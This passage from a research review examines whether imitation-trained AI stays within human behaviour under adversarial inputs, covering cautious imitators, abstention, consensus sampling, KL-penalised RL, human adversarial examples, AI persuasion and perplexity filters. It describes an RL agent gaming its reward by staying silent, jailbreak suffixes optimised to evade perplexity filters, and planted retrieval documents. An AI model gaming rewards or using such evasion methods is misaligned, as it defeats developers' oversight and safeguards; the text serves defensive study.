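Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turned this idea into an algorithm in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it selects the candidates with the highest weights, including more of them when the parameter $\alpha$ is smaller. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it. When the candidates disagree,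 these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead with the remaining probability, $\theta$.

Suppose one candidate brakes at an amber light with probability 0.7 and drives on with probability 0.3, while another brakes with probability 0.6 and drives on with probability 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.1. If one candidate is certain to refuse an input and another is certain to comply, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks.

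If the true policy $\pi_d$ is among the collected candidates, the minimum for an action $a$ can't exceed its true probability. Asking adds another $\theta$ times the true probability, because the demonstrator then chooses. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the imitator's policy $\pi_i$ therefore satisfies

$$\pi_i(a \mid h) \le \big(1 + \theta(h)\big)\,\pi_d(a \mid h).$$

This is the multiplicative bound for a single step, with $k$ never above 2 and close to 1 when the imitator seldom asks.

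The main assumption is that the list of candidates, which may be countably infinite, includes the demonstrator's exact policy with a prior weight $w$ above zero. The probability that this policy ever drops out of the collected candidates is then at most $\alpha / w$. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption infeasible in many realistic settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. Choosing a suitable $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general method for making one.

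They assume very little about the environment, which can be random, can depend on everything that has happened so far, and never has to reset. An adversary who picks each input based on the whole history is one such environment, so the single-step bound covers adversarial inputs. Their results about whole sequences of events also require the environment to be "fair", meaning it responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. An attacker who can tell when the imitator is acting alone, and attacks only then, violates this condition. So does a white-box attacker who uses the imitator's current weights, because these depend on which past actions the demonstrator chose.

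The guarantee costs the demonstrator's time. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the theorem on asking is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must eventually query less and less often. But for two actions, $w = 10^{-3}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the limit $s$ is about $5 \times 10^{19}$, which is too large to rule out an adversary keeping the imitator querying for an impractically long time.

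In a small test, the imitator did far better than this limit suggests. It had about half a million candidate policies for imitating an employee who describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. However, the test's requests arrived at random and were not chosen by an adversary.

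The theorem about whole courses of events limits the probability of a bad event within $t$ steps, given its probability under the demonstrator. Rearranging it shows that the limit is below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability is less than

$$e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}.$$

With the numbers above and 1,000 steps, the exponent is about −360 million, so in practice the theorem applies only to events that the demonstrator would never cause. The guarantee is strong for those events, because the imitator causes them with a total probability of at most $\alpha/w$, which is 1% here.

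Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a prior over policies. Their agent can ask a mentor for help, and they measure its success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe for all $T$ steps. They assume that if an action is right for the mentor in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Despite this assumption, they prove that in general an agent whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could have avoided it with certainty.

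A guarantee is possible again if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough family, and how simple depends on how freely the adversary can choose inputs. The guarantee against an adversary who can choose any input doesn't cover the family of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance", which has infinite Littlestone dimension. Such an adversary can always pick a distance between the longest at which the mentor is known to brake and the shortest at which the mentor is known not to, so the agent is never sure whether the mentor would brake.

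Plaut and colleagues' guarantee can cover the family of braking rules if the adversary chooses only a distribution of inputs, and that distribution gives no region more than $1/\sigma$ times its share under a uniform distribution. This is the same kind of cap as $q(x) \le c\,p(x)$. The family then needs only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no rule brakes for a car 20 metres ahead but not for one 10 metres ahead.

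### Declining to answer

A classifier that can abstain, or decline to answer, does not need a demonstrator available to consult. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for such a classifier on arbitrary test inputs. The learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. An adversary who knows everything, including $h$, then replaces any number of $n$ ordinary test examples with any inputs it likes. Finally, the learner examines the whole unlabelled test batch and decides which inputs to answer.

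To decide, their algorithm searches for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. The algorithm cannot tell from the training data which of the two is right, so it rejects every input on which they disagree and then looks for another rival. It needs the whole batch because an attacker can find one mistake and repeat it, and each copy may look normal on its own even though a dense cluster of copies is suspicious.

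If the true labelling rule belongs to a known family of VC dimension $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, both the share of the batch that the learner answers wrongly and the share of ordinary test examples that it would reject are at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a million examples, each share is at most about 2%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about $10^{15}$ examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the square root for every family, so a much better general bound is impossible. Modern neural networks have VC dimensions far larger than 10, so the guarantee is vacuous for them at realistic amounts of data.

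This result holds for any test inputs, but it limits only the average error rate over the batch. A 2% limit does not stop an attacker who needs only one wrong answer in a million. The result also sets no fixed limit on how many of the adversary's inputs the classifier rejects, which seems unavoidable because some inputs resemble nothing in the training data.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time. The learner may abstain without penalty on inputs that an adversary has injected. If it knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, its error depends on the family's VC dimension rather than its Littlestone dimension, so the braking rules become learnable again.

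For language models, the closest result to a multiplicative bound uses other models, rather than a human, as the reference. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine $m$ models, hoping that at least $s$ are safe. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $m$. After $R$ rejected answers, it abstains.

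Suppose one of three models gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, the other two each give it $10^{-9}$, and $s = 2$. When that answer comes up, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. For every prompt and every set of harmful answers, the total risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This bound doesn't require anyone to know which models are safest or to define harm in advance.

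This protects well against a fault planted in one model. Kalai and colleagues expect it to help less against jailbreaks, because a single adversarial prompt often works on many models, which may then have no safe answers in common. Even harmless language models can have outputs that overlap so little that the algorithm would often abstain.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) claims to remove abstention with an algorithm that records acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and always returns an answer eventually. To improve safety, the algorithm also excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. But if no two models share a possible answer, a system that always replies must sometimes give an answer that at most one of them could give. When $s$ is smaller than $m$, the $s$ lowest probabilities for such an answer are all zero, so giving it would violate Kalai and colleagues'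 guarantee for any $R$. A system that never abstains therefore needs either a weaker guarantee or an assumption that the models' possible answers overlap.

### Restricting actions to a safe set

If engineers can specify exactly which outcomes are unsafe, they can let the imitator propose any action and change any unsafe ones. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a safety layer that does this for a driving policy. An action counts as safe if the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other vehicles do within their physical limits.

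The layer cannot check every possible action, so it checks a sample and extends each result to nearby actions. It computes a risk score for each action it checks, which is negative if the action is safe with some margin. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the action, and an action scores −3, then every action within a distance of 1.5 is also safe. The layer divides the possible actions into boxes and keeps those it can prove safe. If a proposed action falls outside these boxes, the layer moves it into the nearest one. It also stores a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, to use if it finds no safe box at the next step. If the car starts with at least one safe action, it stays safe for the whole planned period.

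On recordings of real motorway traffic, policies with the layer never crashed or left the road, while policies without it did so in 11 to 22% of runs. Policies with the layer followed the human drivers' paths less closely, with an average error over four seconds of 0.57 to 0.60, compared with 0.44 to 0.53 for those without it. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so the experiment did not include an adversary. The guarantee against hostile drivers comes from the proof, which excludes cars behind the imitator.

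This guarantee holds whatever the policy outputs, so an attack that fools only the policy can't cause a collision. But the layer needs the other cars' positions, and if it gets them from the same camera as the policy, an altered image could fool both. The method also requires a known model of how vehicles move, and dividing the actions into boxes is practical only when an action consists of a few numbers, such as acceleration and steering.

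A safety layer keeps the car safe, but it doesn't keep the car's behaviour within the human range. A car that brakes sharply whenever a certain pattern appears is outside that range, even if every stop is safe. Text has no comparable definition of a collision, so nobody can build the safe set in the same way.

### An optimizer held close to an imitator

Developers also use an imitator to restrain a language model trained by reinforcement learning, by penalizing the model for moving away from its imitation-trained base. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the base, the same measure that Melamed and colleagues used to compare prompts.

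According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under a KL penalty is the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty's strength, then rescaled. If this scaled reward is 20 higher for one output than for another, the first output's odds relative to the second rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. An optimizer can therefore find and amplify a tiny error in the base model, as an adversary does by choosing inputs.

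Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why closeness to an imitator doesn't ensure closeness to the person it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, while the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.001, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

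Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more prior weight. The argument starts from any candidate for the demonstrator's policy and adds a rule to behave as before until some event that has never happened, then pursue nearly the highest possible reward. The altered candidate predicts all the data so far exactly as well as the original, so the data can't count against it. If the rule adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the altered candidates keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. An optimizer that follows the rule once the event occurs therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it continues. For a 30-bit rule, that limit is about 21 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

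More training data hardly helps, because the original and altered candidates make the same predictions on all of it. The added data will include some simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly. The optimizer in their argument waits for such an event. An attacker who picks the inputs could supply one immediately, provided that it has a short description.

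No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open base model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and Mixtral played the student. A separate model judged how positive each student reply was, and the agent received more reward for more positive replies. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

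With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because after a few empty replies Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more of them, and further silence added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so spreading the budget over more words did not weaken the effect. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

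A budget of 10 nats lets a policy do with certainty something the base model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers keep answering a student with silence even less often than that, so the agent would be further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Silence is also a mild failure, and the experiment did not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are usually simple.

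They propose using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base. As long as the true policy is among its collected candidates, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The policy could still often do something the person does rarely, but it could not do anything the person never does. It would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

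Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the plausible candidates.

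## Can chosen inputs also push people outside normal human behaviour?

Even an imitator that provably stays within a small factor of human behaviour is only as safe as people given the same input. If an attacker replaces a fraudulent email that fools one clerk in 10,000 with one that fools one in 100, the loss that the guarantee allows rises from \$15 to \$1,500 per email.

A perfect imitator would inherit every human weakness, and a real one adds weaknesses of its own. To separate the two, let $f_{\text{model}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{human}}(x)$ be the probabilities that the model and a person fail on input $x$. The model's excess vulnerability is

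$$V(x) = f_{\text{model}}(x) - f_{\text{human}}(x).$$

Suppose a forged letter fools 30% of clerks and fools a model that perfectly imitates them at the same rate. The model's excess over the human rate is zero, although the company is still vulnerable to forgery. If gibberish makes a model comply 90% of the time and a person 0.1% of the time, the excess is 89.9 percentage points. Measuring the excess requires giving people the same inputs as the model, which few experimenters have done.

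### Altered pictures that mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for changes to pictures that would mislead both networks and people. Nobody can calculate how a small change to a picture would shift a brain's response, so they designed changes to fool ten image classifiers at once and hoped these would also mislead people. They also blurred the networks' input the way the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze.

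The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes to the pictures reached 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is noticeable but generally doesn't alter what an unhurried viewer calls the picture. As a control, participants also saw pictures with the same pattern of changes added upside down. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it almost never misled the networks.

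People made more mistakes with the adversarial pattern than with the flipped one, though the difference was only marginal for spiders and snakes, while it was clear for pets and vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, neither answer on offer was correct. For example, a participant might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". People chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

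When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat-and-dog test, people's error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial pattern and 8.9% with the control. Elsayed and colleagues had believed that people with unlimited time were not fooled. However, Veerabadran and colleagues could not rule out that the strong pattern had caused the extra errors by hiding useful parts of the animals.

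They therefore ran three experiments with changes of only 2 to 16 brightness levels, no time limit, and nearly 400 participants each. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment neither version showed a cat, so participants might have to choose which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. Their choices agreed with the networks' about 53 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes therefore influenced people's choices, but when participants had to classify a single altered picture, they rarely mistook one object for another, even with the largest changes.

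### How much more vulnerable the networks are

In the omelette experiment, when the changes to the pictures were smallest, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the network's shift from chance was about 18 times as large as people's. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive participants answer at random, which pulls the human figure towards 50%, but they consider this a minor factor.

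In the study by Elsayed and colleagues, attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time on two networks that the researchers had not used to build the pictures, but raised people's error rate by at most about 9 points. This rough comparison puts the gap at around 50 points or more, even though participants saw each picture only briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a smaller gap, 17 points, for an adversarially trained network. Model metamers, which use a different method, also show a gap between networks and people.

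Excess vulnerability is a difference between failure rates, so it can be tiny even when the model fails far more often than people do. If people fail on an input once in a million times and the model once in a thousand, the excess is below a tenth of a percentage point, yet the model is outside the range of human responses for any $k$ below 1,000. In a choice between two pictures, the ratio can be small even when the difference is large. People choose each picture about half the time, so the ratio can't go much above 2 even if the network always chooses the attacker's.

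There is no comparable human figure for most attacks on chatbots and robots. It seems safe to assume that meaningless suffixes hardly change people's failure rate, but that is a much less safe assumption for misleading text that people can read.

### Steering people's choices and opinions

Attacks on people can take many steps, as attacks on Go programs do. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built adversaries from recurrent neural networks (networks with a memory of earlier steps) that model how people make choices. The adversaries successfully steered real people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between options for a reward, holding back a response, and making decisions that affect another player. In the reward task, an adversary could adapt the rewards before each choice to what the player had done so far.

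People already make each of the choices in such a task, so the adversary changes how often they make them but does not produce new behaviour. The method matters more here than the tasks, because the adversary can train against a model of human choice and needs real people only at the end.

Conversation gives an attacker much more freedom. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the opinion studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. In the main study this took a median of 14 minutes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with a chat about something else, and how much further the AI systems raised it.

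| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The debaters later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

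The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

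In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

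It is unclear how much of this counts as failure. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has done nothing wrong, and giving 21 pence to charity is ordinary behaviour. The results on false claims are more worrying, because they suggest that an attacker could get similar results by arguing for something untrue. A model that imitated these people well would also be persuadable. The study did not test such models on the same conversations, so it is unknown how much more vulnerable they would be than the participants, if at all.

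### Whether people have equally bad inputs

None of these experiments made anyone act in a way that people never do, possibly because nobody has been able to search properly. FAR.AI suggests in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that people might have adversarial examples too, but that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is a black box. As an example of extreme manipulation, it cites cults, some of whose members have lost their possessions, their liberty or their lives. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it ever makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying inputs.

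Researchers can test far more inputs on a model than on a person. Bhargava and colleagues could try tens of thousands of prompts on a language model that started afresh every time, while no participant in the study by Elsayed and colleagues judged more than 950 pictures. An experimenter can't copy a person, reset them after a failed attempt or calculate gradients through their brain. A person who has seen through one trick will also be more suspicious of the next.

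Using a stand-in for people, such as a set of image classifiers or a model of human choice, avoids some of these limits. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys. Pictures altered using this network swayed both monkeys and people in the predicted direction, though the alterations were not subtle. An accurate imitator of people would be a more general stand-in, but a search against it would probably first find inputs that exploit the imitator's own errors, and most of those inputs would not work on people.

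However, the known attacks on models have almost no effect on people. Studies disagree somewhat about how different people and networks are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels that machines give to such images, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell nearly to chance under tighter controls on the images and answer choices. Even if people can predict a machine's mistake, that doesn't show that they would make it themselves.

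This reply is strong evidence that models have weaknesses that people lack, but weak evidence on whether people have weaknesses of their own. An attack can transfer badly even to a system that has the same weakness, as the KataGo adversary did to Leela Zero. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether the brain's feedback connections make unhurried viewers more robust, or whether those viewers are just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can build from networks without such connections.

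It is therefore still unknown how badly the worst inputs could make a person behave. This matters most for proposals that rely on many imitations of one careful person.

### Showing an overseer only short messages

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this problem in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of himself working together to answer questions. If one copy goes wrong by chance, the others can outvote or correct it. But if a clever argument would convince him to sabotage the work, it will convince every copy that reads it. Security amplification is the problem of combining such agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member.

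His proposal is to divide every question into pieces so simple that none of them can carry an attack. He measures the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$C(Q) = -\log \mu(Q),$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of getting $Q$ when a well-meaning person picks a question at random, using any of many methods. One method, which the person uses half the time, is to take a random question and pick one of the $N$ smaller questions that arise in answering it. A smaller question $Q'$ that arises from many larger questions $Q_i$ then satisfies

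$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

$Q'$ is therefore simpler than its parent question, provided that the parent contributes less than $1/(2N)$ of the sum. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Here [a] stands for material that other copies handle, so the copy answering this piece never reads the whole text. With $N = 16$, each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

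The method works only if the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the simplest pieces. Christiano suggests testing this by paying people to look for attacks. One person writing a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. He expects deliberate searching to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random questions practical. He would feel fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. These numbers are intuitions, but they roughly indicate how short the messages must be. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^8$ two-word phrases, and $10^{30}$ is between the number of seven-word phrases and the number of eight-word phrases.

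In practice, each copy would respond only to something like the billion most common questions. A computer could run an imitator on every question in this permitted set $S$, which is impossible for all strings of even twenty tokens. People would still have to judge the answers, and they could check only a fraction of them by hand.

The persuasion experiments offer some indirect support. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, its effect fell by about 4 points. It still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters did, because a reader who sees the whole conversation can follow an argument spread over many short messages. Christiano's scheme is stricter, since no copy sees the whole argument.

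Limiting the overseer also makes it less capable. A person who translates French well by reading a whole sentence can't always explain how they do it, so the task does not divide into pieces that the copies can do separately. After enough rounds of division, the group may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary instead of translating. *Universality and security amplification* leaves open whether enough copies of this overseer could still solve hard problems by using outside sources of knowledge.

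Questions that are harmless on their own can also lead to harm when their answers are combined. One copy might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the group ends up optimizing for something the user never wanted, and no copy has seen enough of the problem to notice.

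## Does allowing only humanlike text restore the human bound?

Christiano's scheme protects an overseer by allowing only very short messages. A looser rule would allow text of any length that a person might plausibly have written. Gibberish suffixes are unlike anything in an imitator's training data, so a developer who blocks them might hope to keep the model in situations where it imitates people well.

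### The case for refusing gibberish

An average-case guarantee constrains a model most on inputs that are common in the training data, and gibberish is hardly ever among them. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, the adversary gained far less when games began with familiar openings from human play than when they began with random moves. Refusing gibberish also rarely inconveniences users, since they seldom have a reason to send any.

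Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, built a theory on this restriction. They call a sentence meaningful if it can be put together from segments of text found on the internet. Any sentence that a person could have written and posted counts, even if it is false or makes no sense. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of meaningful sentences. They call a language model well trained if, for some threshold $\theta > 0$, every sentence it produces with probability at least $\theta$ is in $\mathcal{M}$.

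They analyse what a user can make such a model do only for prompts in $\mathcal{M}$. If someone feeds the model gibberish, they write, it "operates out of distribution", and nobody can predict its reachable set. If the prompts are meaningful, then with high probability the replies are too, so the model acts as a map

$$F : \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{M}.$$

Allowing only humanlike text roughly keeps the model within the range of outputs, because $\mathcal{M}$ consists of things people could write. The model can still leave the range of responses, since a map from $\mathcal{M}$ to $\mathcal{M}$ can answer a polite question with a threat.

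$\mathcal{M}$ also contains all the toxic text on the internet, and Soatto and colleagues conclude that an adversary limited to meaningful prompts could still steer a chatbot to any meaning, including toxic ones. This conclusion depends on their postulate that for every meaning, some meaningful prompt leads to it. They call this the most fragile part of their analysis, and testing it would take more experiments than anyone can run. They advise putting safeguards on both the input and the output.

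### How perplexity filters work

Nobody can look up a prompt in $\mathcal{M}$, so developers use perplexity as a substitute. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold. A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a long ordinary request can't hide a short burst of nonsense.

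Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the plain and windowed filters against Zou and colleagues' suffixes on five small chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified harmful request in a standard collection, so that only text the attacker had added would trigger the filter. The plain filter caught every attack on four of the models and 99% on the fifth, while the windowed filter caught every attack on all five.

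Averaged over the five models, the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16% across models for the windowed filter. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that flags 6.3% of the others raises about 63 false alarms for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues consider refusing that many users untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences.

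Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, identified which ordinary prompts cause false alarms. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to score about 1,400 machine-made attacks and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words and short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Because many of these prompts were very short and a request with a suffix is long, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set.

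An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is also fluent. Jain and colleagues simulated this by adding perplexity to the quantity that the search minimizes:

$$L(s) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}(s) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}(s).$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with agreement, and the second is low when the text is predictable. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger values of $\alpha$, the suffixes worked no better than sending the harmful request alone. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better, with ten-token suffixes making the models comply 52% of the time and passing a windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for 20-token suffixes.

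In 2023, requiring attacks to be fluent made them much weaker. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the search methods of the time and asked whether better ones would follow, which they did. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks and finds that strong attacks adapted to it keep much of their success, though they need more computation.

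### How many failing prompts a filter can let through

Suppose a filter worked perfectly and let through only prompts that people send with at least some small probability $t$. Suppose also that the model has a good average-case guarantee, so that the prompts on which it fails have a total probability of at most $e$. If $N$ of the allowed prompts fail, each adds at least $t$ to that total. Therefore

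$$N\,t \le e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{e}{t}.$$

For prompts of a fixed length, a limit on perplexity is the same as a limit on probability. A prompt of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of $20^{-20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. If the model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million ($e = 10^{-6}$), up to $10^{20}$ allowed prompts can fail. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths and limits, with the same $e$.

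| Tokens in the prompt | Perplexity limit | Allowed prompts, at most | Failing prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 20 | 1,000 | $10^{60}$ | $10^{54}$ |
| 100 | 20 | $10^{130}$ | $10^{124}$ |

The filter removes nearly all the strings an attacker could otherwise use. Of the roughly $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, a perplexity limit of 20 leaves at most about $10^{26}$, which is still far too many to check. The guarantee allows up to $10^{20}$ failures among them, and an attacker needs only one. The real number of failures may be much smaller, but an average over ordinary prompts cannot show that it is zero.

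A perplexity limit of 20 is also unrealistically strict. The best simple threshold Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, and GPT-2 gives even a harmless four-word sentence a perplexity well above 20.

Very short prompts are the exception, because for them the average-case guarantee is also a worst-case guarantee. Any allowed four-token prompt has a probability of at least $1/160{,}000$, which is more than $e$, so a single failure would break the average-case guarantee. Christiano's limit on message length relies on similar arithmetic. To get the same result for 20 tokens, developers would have to push $e$ below $10^{-26}$, and they could never sample enough prompts to confirm that they had done so.

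Even this calculation overstates how well real filters work, because it assumes $p$ is the true probability that a person sends the prompt. A real filter uses an estimate from a language model, which is also an imitator and makes errors. Alon and Kamfonas found a harmless example. Their attack program started from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks, and prompts that still ended this way had a perplexity below 18. Few people end a request like that, but the perplexity was low because after several exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. An attacker can also search for a prompt that both passes the filter and works against the chatbot, as Jain and colleagues did by putting a term for each goal into one loss.

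### Attacks written in ordinary language

Many prompts that defeat refusals are ordinary prose, which a filter for strange text isn't designed to stop. People wrote such prompts by hand before anyone automated the search. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught almost every machine-made attack but missed all 23 human-written ones in its test set. The human-written prompts had about the same perplexity as regular text. Google's *Gemini* team assessed a perplexity filter against instructions planted in emails and other material that a model reads, and expected it to work only on attacks that people can't read (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

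Automated attacks can now be as fluent as honest text, and sometimes more fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested planted documents meant to spoil the answers of systems that look things up before replying. It measured how well perplexity separates planted documents from genuine ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine text, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.548 for one collection of general questions and 0.760 for another. For a collection of financial texts it was 0.197, because the genuine documents had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the planted ones 11.4. A filter that rejected the least fluent documents in that collection would reject genuine documents more often than planted ones.

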